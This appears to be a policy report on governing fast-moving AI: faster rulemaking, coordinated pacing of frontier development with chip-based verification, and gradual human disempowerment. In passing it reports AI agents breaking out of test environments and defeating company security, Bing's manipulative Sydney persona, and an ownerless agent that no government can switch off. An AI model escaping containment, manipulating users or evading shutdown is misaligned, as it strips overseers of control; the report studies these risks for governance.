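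A trigger based on compliance costs might come too late, because a model can become dangerous before compliance becomes cheap. The delay is probably short for a company like Larkspur, since a model that can do two months of research can presumably write a safety report. But LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* concedes that it is hard to predict when automated compliance will arrive or how quickly costs will fall before then. Rules on dangerous abilities would be safer if the ability itself triggered them, while routine disclosure rules could wait for automated compliance tools.

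People also disagree about how cheap compliance can become. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, expects the cost to fall almost to nothing. O'Keefe and Frazier think more of it will remain, and they count product redesign as well as paperwork. Even if AI wrote every report for free, holding back its best model for a month would still cost Larkspur a great deal.

Reports that take little effort to produce could also overwhelm a regulator whose staff read them all. Companies already send agencies inaccurate or outdated data, according to LawAI, and many agencies lack the resources to do anything about it. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore want regulators to automate some of their own work. For instance, a regulator's AI could compare every report with the developer's test records and refer the doubtful ones to an inspector. But the regulator might have to rent that AI from a company it oversees,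 and the same flaw could then affect both the report and the check.

Automation would also put more government decisions beyond public control. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that if a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head. The Senate confirms department heads, so the article proposes that Congress approve the systems too. But developers update their models every few months. Requiring approval for each update would make the department slow again, while if Congress approved only the first version, later ones could behave in ways it never agreed to.

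### Kornbluh's proposal for faster democratic control

Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, doubts that American agencies can regulate AI under vague laws. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) writes that industry influence and slow procedure had already weakened these agencies. The Supreme Court has now let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. She therefore proposes that Congress write the main duties into statute and give a new expert agency its own source of funding, specific tasks and firm deadlines.

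Her proposal of 30 November 2026 combines ideas from several bills and plans. Congress would set clear duties, such as keeping a working off switch for the most powerful models. A company would have to prove that its model meets safety standards, and independent testers would verify the proof. Under the Beyer-Jacobs bill in the House of Representatives, the government would assign those testers, who would check a model before its release or broad internal use. This would prevent developers from shopping around for a lenient tester, the way banks shopped around for lenient rating agencies.

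Experts would write the standards. Senator Mark Kelly's framework gives science, defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards each level requires. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs already follow similar biosafety levels.

If the agency missed a deadline, a default rule would take effect. Kornbluh takes this idea from hazardous waste law. In 1984 Congress barred companies from burying certain untreated wastes if the Environmental Protection Agency failed to issue treatment standards on time, so companies that might have gained from delay needed the agency to finish. A similar default could bar Larkspur from using its new model widely in-house until the standards existed, and Larkspur would then want the experts to hurry. Once the standards were in place, government-assigned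 testers would examine the model before most of Larkspur's staff could use it.

Kornbluh would also let citizens and state attorneys general sue companies that break the rules. This would restore some of the influence that people lose when experts write standards in six months, although they could only enforce rules, not shape them.

The plan needs money and an active Congress. Kornbluh puts the federal AI testing centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. Specific statutes can also go out of date, as the EU's negotiators found when ChatGPT appeared. Her plan reduces this risk by leaving technical standards to experts, but some of the bills she cites would still put difficult definitions into law. One would ban recursive self-improvement, and its drafters would have to distinguish that from ordinary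 automated research.

### What governments have enacted

By December 2026, governments had enacted parts of several of these mechanisms.

| Mechanism | In law | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | California will designate private verifiers, and Illinois requires audits | Licensed regulators that developers must hire and that answer for outcomes set by government |
| Advance thresholds | The EU uses a computing threshold, and China sets pass marks for AI answers | A threshold for self-improvement |
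| Delegated rules with an expiry date | The European Commission has a renewable five-year power to change its threshold | Rules that lapse unless legislators renew them |
| Automated compliance | No known example | O'Keefe and Frazier's automatability trigger |
| Kornbluh's plan | None of its main federal parts | Statutory duties, deadlines and default rules |

China's pass marks come from a national standards body, which turned the government's 2023 measures on generative AI into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. Hadfield and Clark say China produced this detail quickly, but its government can intervene directly in companies, and nobody knows how the tests affect the quality and cost of the models. The tests also measure what a model will say, which is a poor guide to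 how much research it can do.

California has gone furthest towards a regulatory market. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers may pay these organisations market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the agency must write procedures for suspending organisations over conflicts of interest. These terms address part of the rating-agency problem. But no developer has to hire a verifier, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law a voluntary framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. An earlier draft, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, included a commission to publish safety standards, but the final law omits the commission.

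Illinois requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), but CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) objects that the profession to carry them out doesn't exist yet. California, by contrast, will approve verifiers without requiring anyone to hire them. A software trade association opposed California's approach because it could leave companies facing different rules in different places. OpenAI supported the approach and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on capability.

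California may yet make outside checks compulsory. In September, after AI agents had defeated security measures at AI companies, Newsom used the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to ask a group of experts, including Hadfield, to recommend stronger laws. Their advice informed the recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November. Under these recommendations, which are not yet law, the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement.

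The parts that are law will also take time. California has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for verifiers and until January 2029 to open a registry of AI auditors, after which unregistered auditors may not do work covered by the law. Larkspur would train six more models between December 2026 and the registry's deadline.

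## The view that AI development must be slowed to the speed of institutions

Regulators could also keep up if AI developed more slowly. If a rule takes three years to make and the imaginary company Larkspur trains a new model every four months, Larkspur would have to slow to one model every three years for the rule to be ready before the next model. A coordinated slowdown is a deliberate, verified limit on the speed of frontier AI development. Its advocates in 2026 mostly call it "pacing".

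Supporters of this view disagree about how much to slow down and when. Some only want governments to be able to slow AI development later, if necessary. Others would restrict only the use of AI to improve AI. The strictest would stop all work on more capable models until people know how to make them safe.

### The letter of 28 July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI's abilities might soon grow faster than anyone could understand or control, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball of OpenAI, one of the employees, doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever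 be necessary but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

On the first day, 1,134 people signed the letter, 267 of them anonymously, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By 2 August there were 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter. About 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's signed early, according to a count that Mowshowitz quotes. The letter is therefore better evidence of what senior researchers fear than of what the typical employee thinks.

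Critics attacked it from both sides. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, thought the signatories had played down the danger. He wrote that somebody would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about it the way experts disagree about AI.

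### What a pause would have to specify

In June, Anthropic described what a meaningful slowdown or pause would require. Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

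*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes one way to start and end a pause. A developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities would pause some of its research and notify the other developers, who would pause too. The developers would resume only once they met agreed safety thresholds.

Finding someone to decide disputes is harder. Suppose an American tester reports that a Chinese model has passed the danger threshold, and the Chinese developer replies that the tester used the wrong tasks. Every developer in the scheme would then have to stop work, at great expense, because of a test result that one of them disputes. There is currently no court or agency whose ruling both governments would accept.

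### Limits on automated research alone

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, propose a narrower limit. They would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be severely risky, and at what level. If companies reached that level, the government would give them incentives to move staff and computing power to other work. Some of that work would spread existing AI through the economy, for example by building scientific tools like the protein-structure program AlphaFold. The rest would be defensive, such as repairing software flaws or finding better ways to control AI models.

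They want the US government to prepare now by pursuing seven goals:

- make automated AI research more transparent to government
- build the government's capacity to understand and respond to it
- write a risk strategy that speeds up defensive and commercial uses of AI
- develop verification technology faster
- invest in society's resilience
- extend the American lead in AI
- keep open the option of international cooperation

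Most of these would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small, which is why Fist and Khan chose them. Extending the lead is different. A country that is a year ahead can slow down for a year without falling behind, but building that lead may require the research that the policy is meant to limit. A government could avoid the contradiction by slowing its rivals instead, for instance with export controls on chips, though that would make them less willing to cooperate.

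Amodei also wants to slow AI without stopping it. The plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) starts with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to that of staff. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. By 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was proposing a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

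### A halt, and the case against a permanent one

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until there was broad scientific consensus that such AI would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The ban would leave today's models in use, but it could last forever if scientists kept disagreeing.

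*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes how its forecasters would like events to go. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a course the forecasters call Plan A. They call a full halt Plan S, and think a permanent halt would collapse.

Under Plan A, both countries declare their computing power and stop training new models while they negotiate. Inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory and trace the old ones through sales records. The chips go into licensed data centres that both sides can audit. Training then resumes under a capability limit that the two governments raise together. Companies have to reveal their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. In the mid-2030s, the governments hold AI at about the level of the best human experts for years while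 it works on making its successors safe.

Plan A expects inspectors to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In a country with four million AI chips, the missing 1.5 per cent would be 60,000, enough to fill a large data centre. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that a secret project with that many chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A fifty-year halt could give such a project enough time, and it could also outlast the treaty that enforces it. The US–Russian nuclear arms treaties lasted about three decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran broke down within a few years.

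If Plan A breaks down, each country is supposed to lose its computing power. China's new data centres would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the other country could quickly threaten them. Each country would then destroy its own chips rather than let the other capture them. Neither legislature seems likely to pay for this.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a shared fear would not by itself give America and China a deal. They would still have to settle who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects sites with military links. China has a reason to accept, because it is behind and the deal would bring it level. America would be giving up its lead, and *AI 2040* deals with this by assuming that the American government makes only wise choices. That assumption is reasonable in a statement of what ought to happen,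 but it doesn't explain why America would agree, which is the hardest political step.

### The argument in common

Most of these proposals rest on roughly the same argument:

1. AI may soon speed up its own development so much that people can't understand or control the results.
2. Legislatures, regulators and safety researchers can't speed up enough to match it.
3. They would use extra time to make AI safer.
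4. Developers and governments that won't slow down alone would do so together, if they could check on one another.
5. The extra safety is worth more than what people lose by getting AI's benefits later.

Therefore, governments should prepare to slow AI development together, and should do so if the danger becomes great enough.

The letter's signatories can justify preparing for a slowdown if each of the five premises has a fair chance of being true, because preparation requires few resources and doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. A halt today would be justified only if all five were already true.

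The first premise depends on how fast AI is improving itself, and Fist and Khan call the evidence on this unclear. Some state legislators support the second premise. On 3 September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), who sponsored the New York, Illinois and California laws, wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that AI's advances would probably outpace government action. They asked developers to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. In June, Amodei had said that early government measures were at least a year behind AI.

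A one-year pause would close a one-year gap, but the gap would reopen unless AI then developed more slowly or governments acted faster. So faster rulemaking, of the kind Hadfield, Clark and Kornbluh propose, would reduce how much AI development would need to slow.

### Whether people would use the time

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't effectively act in the world or deceive anyone, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. In 2026, for example, agents broke out of test environments. He argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

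In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a purely American slowdown can't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how hard the safety research is, which nobody knows how to measure in advance.

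The time gained by a slowdown can also be wasted. A company barred from training a larger model can still buy chips and save up ideas, then make one big jump when the limit ends. Plan A has a similar problem because it lets countries build more data centres during the slowdown. If the treaty failed and nobody destroyed the new data centres, the race would resume with more computing power than before. Fist and Khan's proposal would waste less of the time than a simple pause because it moves people and chips to defensive work. But defensive work is hard to separate from work that makes AI more capable, because a better way to make models follow instructions also makes them more useful for research.

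### Why nobody slows down alone

When the letter came out, the economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies a standard idea from game theory to this problem. Suppose Larkspur has one rival, Thornbury, and each must either slow down or race. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for each company, with Larkspur's first.

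| | Thornbury slows | Thornbury races |
|---|---|---|
| Larkspur slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Larkspur races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Thornbury slows, Larkspur gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If Thornbury races, Larkspur gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Larkspur therefore does better by racing whatever Thornbury does, and Thornbury is in the same position. They both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had slowed.

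Inspections and penalties can change this. Suppose an inspector catches a company that races with probability *p*, and the penalty takes away *F* points. Racing now scores an average of 4 − *pF* against a rival that slows and 1 − *pF* against one that races. Slowing still scores 3 and 0, so it is better in both cases if *pF* is more than 1. The heavier the penalty, the less cheating the inspector has to catch. With a penalty of 2 points, the inspector must catch more than half of it, and with a penalty of 5, more than a fifth.

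An American court could impose a heavy penalty on Larkspur, but no court could do that to China, which would mostly have to fear that America would start racing again.

Anthropic describes its preferences differently. It expects that it would slow down if other leading developers verifiably did so, which means it would rather slow down together than race ahead alone. If racing alone scores 2 instead of 4, neither company needs the threat of a penalty to slow down, and each will do so once it is confident that the other will. Outsiders can't tell which table is right, because a company that secretly preferred to race would have good reason to say the same thing.

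### What inspectors could see

Anthropic points out that training a model is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The chips and electricity used for training are also used to serve ordinary customers, and a developer that secretly kept training during a pause could end up in the lead. Arms control treaties have overcome similar problems, but the inspection systems and trust took decades to build.

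The chip supply is the best starting point for inspectors because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. Sales records show where most of the chips went, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how satellite images can help monitor large data centres during construction and operation. But developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites, so a search for large data centres may miss a network of smaller ones.

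A chip can also help prove its location. An inspector's computer sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. If the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of that computer, because no signal travels faster than light. The test fails if someone extracts the key and answers from another machine.

Regulators can locate a chip without knowing what it is computing. Monitoring devices could help enforce a ban on large training runs by measuring the traffic between chips, which is usually heaviest during such runs. Automated AI research is harder to detect because an agent that designs experiments for Larkspur uses chips in much the same way as an agent that writes software for a bank. To tell them apart, someone has to read the agents' work, which an embedded evaluator could do but a satellite couldn't. The milder policy of limiting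 only automated research may therefore need more intrusive inspection than a ban on large training runs.

Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concludes that some international AI agreements are verifiable in practice, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile weapons. Counting chips also can't reveal whether someone has found a better algorithm. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic argues that researchers will probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Others reply that most such discoveries depend on large-scale computing, and that Plan A also tries to slow work on algorithms. If the critic is right, chip controls can delay superhuman AI for some time but not indefinitely.

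### The antitrust suit

Even an agreement among American companies to slow down faces a legal obstacle. On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published his first essay, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, making paid subscriptions worth less.

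Antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrain competition over price or quality. The subscribers must first prove there was an agreement, and four executives praising the same idea in public may not amount to one. If there was an agreement, good intentions may not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

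Any of these companies may lawfully slow down alone, and all of them may obey a statute that slows everyone down. They take a legal risk if they promise each other to slow down, which is how they would escape the trap in the table if government did nothing. Bores and other state legislators asked for such a framework nine days before Amodei's essay, but their request doesn't protect companies from federal antitrust law.

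Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the federal government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption to start. Both could be right, because exchanging safety test results carries much less legal risk than agreeing how quickly to improve a product. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, although the White House has since supported steps similar to embedded evaluation. The subscribers' lawyer complains that private companies would control AI safety through deals among themselves. The subscribers don't object to the companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

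### Who gains and who waits

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar objection. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit could protect Anthropic's position if new companies couldn't afford the inspections. But a cap on the most capable models would hold back the leaders and let others catch up. The AI Futures Project expects the leading companies to oppose Plan A strongly. Whom a limit favours depends on its details, which is a good reason not to let the leading companies write them.

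Delay also does harm. If AI would otherwise have produced a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, a two-year slowdown means 200,000 more deaths. Someone who fears that AI could kill all eight billion people would accept those deaths if the slowdown lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.0025 percentage points, but someone who thinks the worst realistic outcome is a very expensive cyberattack would not. Whether people accept the fifth premise therefore depends mostly on how bad they think the worst case is.

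Fist and Khan hope to avoid much of this loss by moving resources into medicine and other applications. Plan A also predicts large benefits from a slower race. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, even with this slowdown the economy would roughly double every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work. The rest would live mainly on a government dividend.

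## The view that institutions lose their foundation when people are no longer needed

Some researchers worry less about how fast AI improves than about what happens when governments and companies no longer need people. They argue that laws, markets and elections have served ordinary people largely because governments and companies depended on those people. If AI takes over the work, they expect the pressure to serve people to weaken even if every law stays in force, whether the change takes five years or fifty. They ask why a government would then keep paying a dividend like Plan A's.

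*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces the human participation on which these have depended. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did what its owner asked and none sought power, because companies and governments would have their own reasons to replace people.

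### What institutions have needed from people

The argument starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that these systems depend on human work and thought, so they break down if they neglect people too badly. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a large society that could do without its people.

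In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. A café sells coffee because people want it and can pay for it, and they can pay mostly because some other business needs their work.

A ruler who wanted skilled workers, taxpayers and a willing army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on guards, who can refuse orders to shoot.

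Culture has depended on people's attention. An idea survives only if people repeat it, and a belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with that community. This has never prevented harmful ideologies, but it has limited the damage they could do before they ran out of followers.

### What changes when AI does the work

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. The next premise is that AI may be able to do that other work too. Competition then pushes companies and states to replace people. A company that waits for people to approve its decisions loses customers to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps people in charge of its defences fears a rival that has automated its own. Students and employers may stop investing in a skill before AI has mastered it, because they expect it soon will.

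People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose they spend 70 of every 100 dollars in an economy, and their spending grows by 5 per cent a year while the whole economy grows by 20 per cent, because AI-run companies buy more and more from one another. After ten years people are spending 63 per cent more than before, but their share of the economy has fallen from 70 per cent to 18. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities, even though the economy is very rich.

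A state that draws its revenue from AI would have less reason to care whether its citizens prosper. Automating the police and army would leave fewer people who could refuse its orders, and surveillance could let it stop protests before they began. Elections might continue, with politicians asking AI what to propose, how to write it and what existing law means.

A small example has already appeared in culture. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily, whether or not it is useful to people.

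### Why one system may not rescue another

If the economy stops serving people, the state could in principle tax AI profits heavily and pay everyone a dividend. People would get their spending power back, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them and could threaten to cut the payments. Voters could still remove the government. However, AI companies would have plenty of money to lobby for a lower tax, and their systems would produce much of the news and entertainment from which voters learned about the tax.

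Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the dividend solves an economic problem by relying more on the state. Other remedies also shift the burden. A government that protects people from AI propaganda gains power over what they may say. Giving voters more direct control over the government makes it more vulnerable to whatever an AI-made culture persuades them to want. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to gain this kind of influence over both regulation and public attitudes.

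Kulveit and colleagues show how a failure in one system could damage the others, but they don't show that the damage would spread faster than people could repair it. The links between the systems could also work in people's favour, since prosperous voters can demand good laws, which protect their prosperity.

### Remedies and their cost

Their first remedy is for governments to track the share of the economy that goes to AI, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how hard new laws are for people to understand. Governments could also limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support human work.

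Limits of this kind reduce the value AI would produce, and the more they reduce it, the harder companies will try to get round them. A country that adopts them alone may fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect the limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. The researchers also want to strengthen people's influence through faster, more representative democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue faithfully for a person's interests. In the longer run, they want research on keeping a whole society of people and AI systems aligned with human interests, which they call "ecosystem alignment". They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

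### A technology the law permits but can't restrain

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, reaches a similar conclusion from legal theory. He describes two stages. In the first, which he calls "venture legalism", companies use existing law to build AI quickly and profit from it. For example, they collect text and pictures from the internet to train their models and claim that this is lawful, while artists and writers say it is theft. A court can settle this dispute because it is about whether a company broke a rule.

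In the second stage, the trained system acts in ways its makers didn't choose. Veitch argues that its actions are neither legal nor illegal, because the system is not a legal person and no threat of punishment can influence it. He calls this "a-legality", a term from the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl. His most extreme example is an AI agent that runs on a blockchain, a record spread across many computers, and controls its own money and computing power. No government can easily switch it off.

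In Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, AI can make a state more powerful by giving it obedient officials and soldiers, while the people lose power. In Veitch's account, the state loses power too, because even a dictatorship can't punish an AI agent or count on its loyalty.

Veitch's claim is too broad for a case like the attack on Hugging Face, where the company that ran the models could be held liable for negligence. His argument is stronger for agents with no owner. He also considers the objection that law can withdraw a protection it once gave the powerful, as when English law let a husband rape his wife without legal consequence until the early 1990s. Veitch replies that controlling AI through law would mean giving up the legal concepts that support a capitalist economy, such as property and individual rights. But a narrower rule, such as making anyone who launches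 an agent liable for what it does, wouldn't require that.

### Damage from AI that works as intended

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue that today's AI damages institutions even when people use it exactly as its designers meant. Their argument doesn't assume that AI will escape control or do all human work. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a whole field, such as medicine or journalism, which keep individual hospitals and newspapers trustworthy.

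In their account, expertise suffers first. If an AI system gives correct answers, staff stop practising and have less know-how to pass on to their successors. If it gives wrong answers, staff spend their time finding and fixing them. Better AI would leave fewer mistakes to fix but make the loss of practice worse.

AI can also hide decisions that people ought to be able to question. When an insurer's system rejects a claim, the patient may learn only that the treatment now costs more, not whether there was a good reason. Hartzog and Silbey contrast this with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer warning of American missiles false and didn't pass it on, a role no one fills in an automated chain of command.

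Finally, they worry that AI isolates people from their colleagues. In one study they cite, 42 per cent of employees who received careless AI-generated work from a colleague came to see that colleague as less trustworthy.

They call AI a "death sentence" for civic institutions, which goes well beyond this evidence. In his Jotwell review of the article, Paul Horwitz discusses a reply by Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School. Perlman asks what AI is being compared with, since someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. Horwitz adds that public trust in institutions was falling long before people had chatbots, and he compares AI to fuel poured on a house that is already burning.

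Relying on AI isn't always a loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real chatbot use, treats deference to AI as harmful only when it distorts people's view of reality or leads them to judgements or actions that aren't truly their own. It does allow for a link to the larger danger, because teams of people and AI might produce work that reflects human values less well than people's own work does, and still win business by being more efficient.

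### Whether people would let it happen

A society losing its influence would probably fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He expects strikes, riots, political movements and new laws to redirect AI. He expects the outcome to differ between countries, since the European Union has a stronger tradition of protecting workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party controls its economy more tightly than either. People may even react so strongly to the prospect of superhuman AI that they change its course before it arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". The employees' letter of July 2026, which asked for the means to slow AI development, could be an early sign of this.

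His historical examples are less reassuring than he suggests. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, but Jedlička concedes that the direct effect was often short-lived. American screenwriters did better in 2023, when their strike won limits on the use of AI. They won because the studios needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage. Protest therefore seems most likely to work while employers and governments still need the protesters. Jedlička also accepts that the drift could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

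Ownership is another possible defence. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson points out that wages may disappear, but the income from AI has to go to somebody, by default the owners of the companies and machines. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than half and give the proceeds to people. Davidson can't see how the leaders of America, China and the top AI companies would lose power to AI that was truthful and did what they wanted, since there are few of them and their AI could warn them and help them cooperate. He guesses that everyone losing power even though AI is well aligned is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

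Owners have lost power before, though. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave the example of the English aristocracy in an interview. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the wealth that industry created went to other people. Owners also need a state that enforces property rights. If it stopped doing so after wages had disappeared, most people would have nothing to fall back on.

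Even if Davidson is right that a few owners and officials would keep their influence, everyone else would lose theirs, and he accepts that states would then have less incentive to look after their citizens. The dispute is about whether those few would lose control as well.

### People without economic leverage

Some groups have kept or gained rights even though few employers needed them. Pensioners in rich countries do little paid work, but they vote and receive a large share of public spending. Disabled Americans won the Americans with Disabilities Act in 1990, when many of them had no job. Both groups had votes, relatives and a good moral case, and most working people expected to grow old or knew they might become disabled.

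These cases show that a group can have rights without economic leverage of its own, but not what happens when hardly anyone has such leverage. A government that abolished pensions would lose the support of pensioners' working children, on whose taxes it depends. If it no longer needed those taxes, pensioners would have to rely on their votes and on other people's sense of justice.

Being needed hasn't always brought people rights. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people, and the Gulf states depend on migrant workers who have no vote there. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions stop serving people they don't need, which is consistent with institutions exploiting people they do need. But these examples suggest that keeping people in work wouldn't be enough to protect them.

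### Oil states and Norway

The closest thing to a real test is the rentier state, a country that gets much of its revenue from rent on a resource such as oil, most of it paid by foreigners. Kulveit and colleagues use such states as a partial precedent. A government that doesn't tax its citizens gives them less reason to demand a say, and it can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

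Researchers disagree about how strong this pattern is. In 2001, Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and reported in 2011 that relying on natural resources did not make them more authoritarian.

Norway is the best-known counterexample. It found large oil reserves in 1969, became very rich and remained a democracy. It puts its oil revenue into a public fund and limits how much of it the government may spend each year. Botswana discovered diamonds in 1967, a year after independence, and has held regular elections since.

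There are two good explanations for why Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. One is that Norwegians already had a parliament, independent courts and universal suffrage decades earlier, which suggests that strong institutions can survive large revenues that don't depend on citizens' work. The other is that Norway still needs its people to staff its hospitals and army and to pay high taxes. Oil states may therefore be too mild a comparison, because a state that ran on AI could also use it to teach classes and arrest protesters, and so could do without its people in a way no oil state ever has.

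### Protections written in advance

Norway's example supports the reply that people can write protections while they still hold power. For example, a constitution could give every citizen a share of AI income or require that people command the police and the army. It could also make these clauses very hard to amend.

Davidson is less worried about timing because he thinks the process will be gradual, so people will understand it better as it unfolds and will have powerful AI to help them respond. But waiting is risky because the early signs may be good. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a time as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Voters earning more than ever before might see no reason to amend the constitution.

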